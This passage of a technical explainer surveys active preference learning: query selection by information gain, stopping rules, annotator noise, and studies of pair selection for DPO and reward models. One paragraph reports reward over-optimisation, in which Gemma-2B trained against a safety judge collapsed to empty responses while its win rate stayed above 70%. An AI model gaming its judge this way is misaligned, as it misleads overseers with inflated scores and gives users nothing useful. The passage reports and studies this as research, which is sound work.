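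A demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives, but if it comes before the questions, the learner can use it to choose them. Bıyık and colleagues present the advantage of starting with a demonstration as a theorem. Their argument is sound for a single question but needs more support for a longer series, because picking the best question each time doesn't always produce the best series. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only by a small margin.

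They also compared the combination with learning from demonstrations alone. Fifteen people trained a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants judged that the combination produced the better robot and preferred to use it again (p < 0.05 for both). With demonstrations alone, when the obstacle was close to the target, the learner sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that the robot never reached for the target. But people didn't find the combined method any easier. They had to wait about 45 seconds for each question, which the learner chose by volume removal, and one participant found it hard to tell what the questions were about.

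Palan and colleagues also include the demonstration as a third option alongside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the next question. Every question then contains at least one reasonable trajectory, even if the search for the other two finds only poor ones.

### When to stop

Later questions are usually worth less than earlier ones. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, measured in bits, and stop when

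information gain − cost

is negative for every available question. The cost can reflect the time an answer takes, or it can be lower for pairs that are easier to interpret. In one test, the researchers lowered it for pairs that differed mainly in a single feature. In simulations, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

They also offer a proof that this rule is optimal, but it assumes that the later questions are fixed in advance. If the learner can choose them after seeing the earlier answers, stopping when the rule says to can be a mistake. Suppose the learner gives one hypothesis a probability of 90% and two others 5% each, and the annotator never errs. The best available question tests the leading hypothesis and is worth 0.47 bits. If every question costs 0.48 bits, a learner following the rule will stop. But there is a 10% chance that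 the answer would rule out the leading hypothesis, and a question that separates the other two would then be worth 1 bit. With that possible second question included, asking is worth about 0.04 bits more than stopping.

The cost of a question is hard to set because nobody knows how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users and chose the cost that ended the questions once accuracy had levelled off. A developer would need a realistic simulation of the users to do the same.

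### Differences that don't change behaviour

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike, but some of it makes no difference to what the robot does. Suppose the robot can only produce run A, which is faster, or run B, which is cleaner. With the features given earlier, B is better if cleanliness matters more than twice as much as speed. The learner assigns equal probability to cleanliness mattering 1, 3 or 6 times as much as speed. The robot should produce A in the first case and B in the other two.

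One question could separate the 1 from the 3 and the 6, and another could separate the 6 from the 1 and the 3. If the annotator makes no mistakes, each question provides 0.92 bits of information on average. After the first question, the robot can always choose the correct run. After the second, its chance of choosing correctly is only two in three, the same as if it had asked nothing.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by scoring each question by how similar the rewards in the updated belief are expected to be. The developer can define similarity by behaviour, for instance by whether two rewards rank trajectories in the same order. In the cup example, suppose two rewards are similar if they lead to the same run. Two rewards drawn at random from the belief are then similar 56% of the time at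 the start, and 100% of the time if we ask the first question or 67% if we ask the second.

The definition of similarity has to fit the situations the robot will face. If the robot later gains a third option, such as a very slow run that spills nothing, the difference between 3 and 6 may start to matter. A learner that ignored this difference will have to ask about it then, while one that chose its questions by ordinary information gain may already have data on it.

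### Choosing what to rate

The information-gain formula also works for ratings, where the answer is the grade. The search is smaller because each question involves one option instead of two.

The best question may be different, though. If ratings have normal noise with standard deviation s, and the learner's belief about an option's reward is normal with variance v, the gain is

½ log₂(1 + v/s²).

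When s is the same for every option, the learner should ask about the option whose reward it knows least about. No question is harder than another in this model, so the learner doesn't have to weigh its own uncertainty against the person's. For a comparison, it should choose the pair whose difference in reward it is least sure of. If the learner is unsure how much a feature is worth but both options have the same amount of it, comparing them reveals nothing about the feature's worth, though rating either one would.

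When people rate with a few grades instead of a continuous scale, some questions are again harder than others, because a person will hesitate over an option near the boundary between two grades. Suppose a run scores 2 under one hypothesis and −1 under another, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. With three grades and cut-points at 0 and 1.5, rating this run gives 0.36 bits of information. Comparing it with a run whose score is known to be 0.5 gives 0.31 bits, so the rating is slightly better in this case.

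The calculation assumes that the learner knows where the annotator's cut-points are. If it doesn't, part of the information in each rating is about how strict the annotator is rather than what the reward should be. Bıyık and colleagues faced the same problem with the unknown threshold for "about equal". One solution is to count only information about the weights. Another is to learn about the weights and the annotator together, which is faster to compute but uses some questions to learn about the annotator. Active selection can also change the ratings themselves. A learner that looks for unfamiliar options will show the annotator a wider range of behaviour, and people's use of a scale depends on the range they have seen.

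### When the model of the annotator is wrong

The learner uses its model of how people choose to estimate which questions a person can answer confidently. If that model has no noise, the second term of information gain is always zero. The learner then selects questions based only on its own uncertainty, so it will select the comparison between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, just as volume removal would.

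Underestimating the noise also makes the learner overconfident. Suppose the model predicts that answers to query 2 will split 95:5 under one hypothesis and 5:95 under the other, but people are tired and the splits are 70:30 and 30:70. The learner expects 0.71 bits of information from each answer but gets 0.12. If it asks three times and gets the same answer each time, it will put the odds for the hypothesis favoured by that answer at nearly 7,000 to 1, when they should be about 13 to 1. It then expects almost no information from further questions about these two hypotheses, so it stops asking before it can find its mistake.

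A missing feature causes a different error. If someone prefers run B because the robot's motor is quieter, but the features include only speed and cleanliness, the learner will infer that the person cares about cleanliness and choose its next questions accordingly. When the model is wrong, its best fit depends on which pairs people compare, so active selection can also change the learned scores even if people's preferences stay the same.

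The questions also affect the person who answers them. Bıyık and colleagues cite later work that found that easy questions chosen by information gain can make people think the robot hasn't understood their earlier answers. They might then start to exaggerate, which the model doesn't account for.

A developer can check for some of these errors by mixing in a few randomly chosen pairs and repeating some of them later. If people contradict themselves on 30% of the repeats but the model predicts 10%, its noise level is too low and its estimates of information gain are too high.

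## Whether chosen questions beat random ones

Choosing questions should reduce the number of answers needed most when a reward has only a few parameters, because random questions soon stop narrowing the range of plausible weights. The evidence from people is weaker than this argument, because Bıyık and colleagues' user studies of choosing questions by information gain did not include random questions for comparison.

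People did supply comparisons for Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*. They wanted to sort items, such as X-ray images by severity of disease, and assumed that each item's score is a weighted sum of known attributes. Their rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

σ′(gap) × standard error of the gap,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function at the estimated gap. This product is roughly the standard error of the predicted win probability. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so the learner will ask about a pair with a gap of 3 only if it is over five times as unsure of that gap as it is of a near-tie's. People made the comparisons in three of the four test tasks, and the rule needed fewer of them than other active-learning rules. But sorting items is easier to evaluate than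 robot control, where a policy also has to act on the learned reward.

### Neural rewards for robots

The advantage of chosen questions is harder to find with neural reward models. Christiano and colleagues had already found that random questions did better on some tasks than questions chosen by ensemble disagreement. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, note that QPA, a leading method for robot control, still picks its questions at random from the current policy's behaviour. They blame the supply of trajectories, since a policy trained on the current reward keeps doing similar things and every available pair looks much the same. Ensembles don't help much, because their members soon agree. In a navigation test, policies trained on different members of one ensemble took largely overlapping paths.

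PB² trains several policies at once and gives most of them a bonus for visiting places that distinguish them from the others. A policy loses the bonus if its predicted return falls too far below that of a reference policy. The trajectories in each resulting pair were easier to tell apart, and the method was more robust to a simulated annotator's mistakes about similar trajectories.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, also changed what the robot tries. Their learner has ensembles that predict rewards, the effects of actions and long-run value. While it still has questions left, it plans actions that promise a high reward or that the ensembles are unsure about. It then ranks pairs of clips by

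score = mean of p + standard deviation of p,

where p is the probability each reward model gives to the first clip winning.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 76.1% with the full method, 69.3% without its query selection, and 62.6% without either query selection or planning for uncertainty. A program answered the questions using the true reward. In a separate test, the method's selection rule beat rules based on disagreement and entropy, but the test did not include random selection, so the size of any advantage over random questions is unclear.

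The formula can favour a question whose answer the learner can already predict, which has almost no information gain. If half the reward models give the first clip a 95% chance of being preferred and half give it 5%, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. If they all give it 99%, the score is 0.99. Rules that favour large predicted gaps have since done well with language models too, though only in some conditions.

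### Choosing among one model's own responses

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses, a judge compares some of them, and DPO trains the policy on the verdicts. The experiments used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and 10,000 examples for each of harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were AI systems, ranging from DeBERTa, a small reward model, to GPT-5.

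The active rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y|x) over several responses. From those prompts, it then selects the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The alternative was to pick pairs at random.

The study covers 27 combinations of model, judge and type of data. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of them, and active selection in the other 10. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations judged by GPT-5 or one of its smaller versions. Most averages came from only three training runs, and many of the differences are too small to mean much, but a few are large. With GPT-5 mini judging harmlessness, one model's win rate was 85% after random selection and 66% after active selection.

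Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time might be acceptable if active selection saved many labels from expensive experts, but here it saved none.

### Higher win rates, lower ability

Oh and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven standard benchmarks of general ability. Some models won more comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell. For example, after random selection with the DeBERTa judge, one model won 98% of harmlessness comparisons but lost 5.3 percentage points of benchmark accuracy.

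In an extreme case, with the safety reward model Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Empty responses can't contain anything harmful, which may be why Beaver scored them higher. This over-optimisation can't be detected from a win rate computed by the same judge the policy has learned to exploit, but it can be detected with the benchmarks, whose correct answers don't depend on the judge.

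Active selection sometimes prevented these collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, it lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with one judge and 12.4 with another under random selection, but almost nothing under active selection. Results differed widely between runs, and a single collapse among three runs is enough to produce an average loss of that size.

Active selection didn't reliably prevent large losses in accuracy. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. In one of those three, a Llama model trained on general instructions lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random selection. Checking the model's ability during training would be a quicker safeguard than a selection rule that takes 20 times as long.

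### Choosing among responses from 30 models

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got much better results from active selection. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected responses from 30 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A selection rule picked two of the responses, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The response with the higher average score was marked as preferred. They trained an ensemble of reward models on these preferences and used it to guide the selection of later pairs.

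Three of the rules come from the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner tries to find the best option by repeatedly picking two and seeing which one wins. These rules use the ensemble's predictions to give each response a range of plausible rewards, equal to the mean prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

Suppose the ranges for four answers are 3.0 to 3.4 for A, 2.6 to 3.2 for B, −1 to 2 for C, and −3 to −2 for D.

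InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability is least certain. Here that is B and C, since B's chance of beating C could be anywhere from 65% to 99%.

Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each answer from that answer's range and picks the answer with the highest draw. It then redraws until a different answer has the highest draw, and compares the two. Only A and B can have the highest draw here, so it compares A with B.

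MaxMinLCB finds each answer's lowest plausible chance of beating its toughest rival. This chance is highest for A, at 45% against B, so the rule compares A with B.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for choosing pairs with large gaps in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest answer from one random draw and the lowest from another, so it pairs D with either A or B. DeltaUCB picks A and D, the pair in which one answer has the highest plausible chance of beating the other.

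The researchers compared the rules by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows the gain over the untrained model in percentage points. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks, and the last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain as a reward model |
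|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random responses, with one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen: a large Qwen model over a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

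The researchers treat differences of less than 0.8 points in fine-tuning and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, all three dueling bandit rules did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. For reward models, InfoMax did about as well as random selection, and the other two did worse.

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection in fine-tuning came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses, but DRTS also did better on mathematics, following instructions and truthfulness.

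The saving applies only to labels. Every prompt still needed responses from 30 models, and the researchers had the judge score all of them in advance so that they could test many rules. The extra computing might be worthwhile for a developer who pays experts for each judgment but not for one who uses a cheap AI judge.

### Why large gaps helped

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended, but then compared them with each other. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and two good responses may differ only in wording, or the judge may prefer one arbitrarily. DRTS and DeltaUCB kept the preferred responses good but paired them with much worse ones, which made the differences larger and the labels more reliable.

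InfoMax failed for another reason. It chooses pairs whose ranking is uncertain, even when both responses are mediocre. Comparing them may improve the reward model's estimates, but it gives the policy a poor example to learn from.

Pairs with large gaps reveal little about the annotator's preferences. When the learner gives one response a 98% chance of winning, the annotator's answer provides at most 0.14 bits of information on average. DeltaQwen is the extreme case. It uses no judgments and always labels the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, yet it had the best fine-tuning result. Much of the benefit must therefore come from which responses are in the training data, and less from the judge's verdicts.

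Judgments are still needed, however. DeltaQwen produced by far the worst reward model, probably because every pair came from the same two models. It also fell well behind with IPO and SimPO, two training methods related to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed near the top. Random selection did much better with those methods than with DPO, but only with a large dataset.

### Whether the two studies conflict

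The rule that Oh and colleagues tested favours large gaps, as DRTS and DeltaUCB do, but it failed where they succeeded. The main difference is probably the pool of responses. Responses that one policy writes to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, so a selection rule has few large gaps to choose from. Responses from 30 models of very different sizes range from poor to excellent, and a random pair often covers only a small part of that range. If this explanation is right, DRTS should help less when all the responses come from one model.

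The two studies also measured gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues used an ensemble that learned from the judge's verdicts. Oh and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward, which depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. At the start of training, every gap is therefore zero, and the second step of the rule has no basis for choosing. Later, the largest gaps show where the policy has changed most, which may not be where the responses differ most in quality.

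The training methods also differed. In online DPO, new responses replace old ones as the policy changes, so even random pairs stay relevant. Melikidze and colleagues instead built a fixed dataset, in which many preferred responses came from models far stronger than the one they trained. Access to stronger models can't fully explain the results, though, because double Thompson sampling also found strong responses and still did worse than random selection.

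Neither study shows how the rules would work with human annotators. An AI judge takes as long over a near-tie as over an obvious choice, and it doesn't get tired or start guessing. People find large gaps easier to judge, so DRTS might save them effort as well as labels. But they might also learn little from confirming obvious choices and stop paying attention.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

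A developer can also choose which prompts to ask about. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, have the policy write several responses to each prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the winner of every pair, and calculate

preference variance = average of (p − ½)²,

where p is the predicted probability that one response beats the other. The result is 0 if all the responses are equally good and can't exceed 0.25. Three responses with the cup runs' values of 2, 1 and −1 have a preference variance of 0.13. With values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it is about 0.001.

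Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. A prompt with low variance can therefore produce only a small update. The theorem doesn't imply that a prompt with high variance will produce a large update, or that a large update will improve the policy.

The experiments covered two models and two sets of prompts. In all four cases, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than training on a random half, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The same measure also beat choosing prompts by the largest reward gap between any two responses. A single terrible response can create a large gap even when the variance is low. If four responses have a reward of 0 and a fifth has −10, the gap is 10 and the variance is 0.10. Five responses spaced evenly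 from −3 to 3 have a smaller gap, 6, but a higher variance, 0.17.

In another experiment, a model trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts had a win rate of 37.0%, slightly above the 36.4% of a model trained on all of them. An AI judge produced this dataset's labels, although Guo and colleagues call them human. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on a random 10% of prompts, which might have done as well. The method needs a good reward model before it can choose prompts, so a developer starting from scratch would first have to collect comparisons some other way.

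### How many labels a problem needs

Large gaps are a poor choice if the goal is to put every pair in the right order. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study this goal for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the highest value of

uncertainty about the gap − size of the estimated gap,

where the uncertainty is half the width of a confidence interval. If one pair has an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, its score is −1. The learner already knows which response is better and has no reason to ask. If another has a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.8, its score is 0.6. The learner asks about the second pair, although it is less sure how large the first gap is.

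How many questions this saves depends on the problem. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A standard rule that reduces the largest uncertainty asks about every pair almost equally often, so each gets about as many questions as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as d/ε². The greedy rule stops asking about easy pairs once it has settled them, so its total grows as d + 1/ε². With 10 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these expressions equal 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage disappears if all the gaps are equally small.

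Zhao and Jun also analyse a second, more complex algorithm. The main term in its label requirement is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of (variance of z's estimated gap under λ) / (z's true gap)²,

where z is a pair and λ is the share of questions that each pair receives. The best plan therefore gives the most precision to the pairs with the smallest gaps. They prove that no reliable method can do much better than this term when the true gaps are moderate. If no gap exceeds 2, ρ* is at most 1.2 times the corresponding term in the lower bound. If gaps can be as large as 5, the factor rises to 19. The algorithm's full requirement includes other terms and constants, so it may need many more labels than the minimum.

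Unlike the two language-model studies, Zhao and Jun's study tested its greedy rule on human labels from HH-RLHF. They kept a language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active rules. The resulting rewards were also better at picking the best of eight responses, according to two AI judges, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun didn't use the rewards to train a policy.

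A simulation showed why questions shouldn't be chosen by closeness alone. Of 100 pairs, 40 had small gaps and depended largely on the same combination of features. Always asking about the closest pair used most of the questions on those 40 and revealed too little about the rest. Zhao and Jun's more complex algorithm settled more pairs than any of the alternatives.

Even a perfect rule for choosing questions can use many answers on distinctions that hardly matter. When two responses differ by 0.1 in reward, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, so it takes roughly 1,500 answers to establish which is better. A policy that picked the worse response would lose only 0.1 in reward. People are also most likely to guess on such pairs. The HH-RLHF test couldn't measure that difficulty because each pair had only one label, recorded years earlier.
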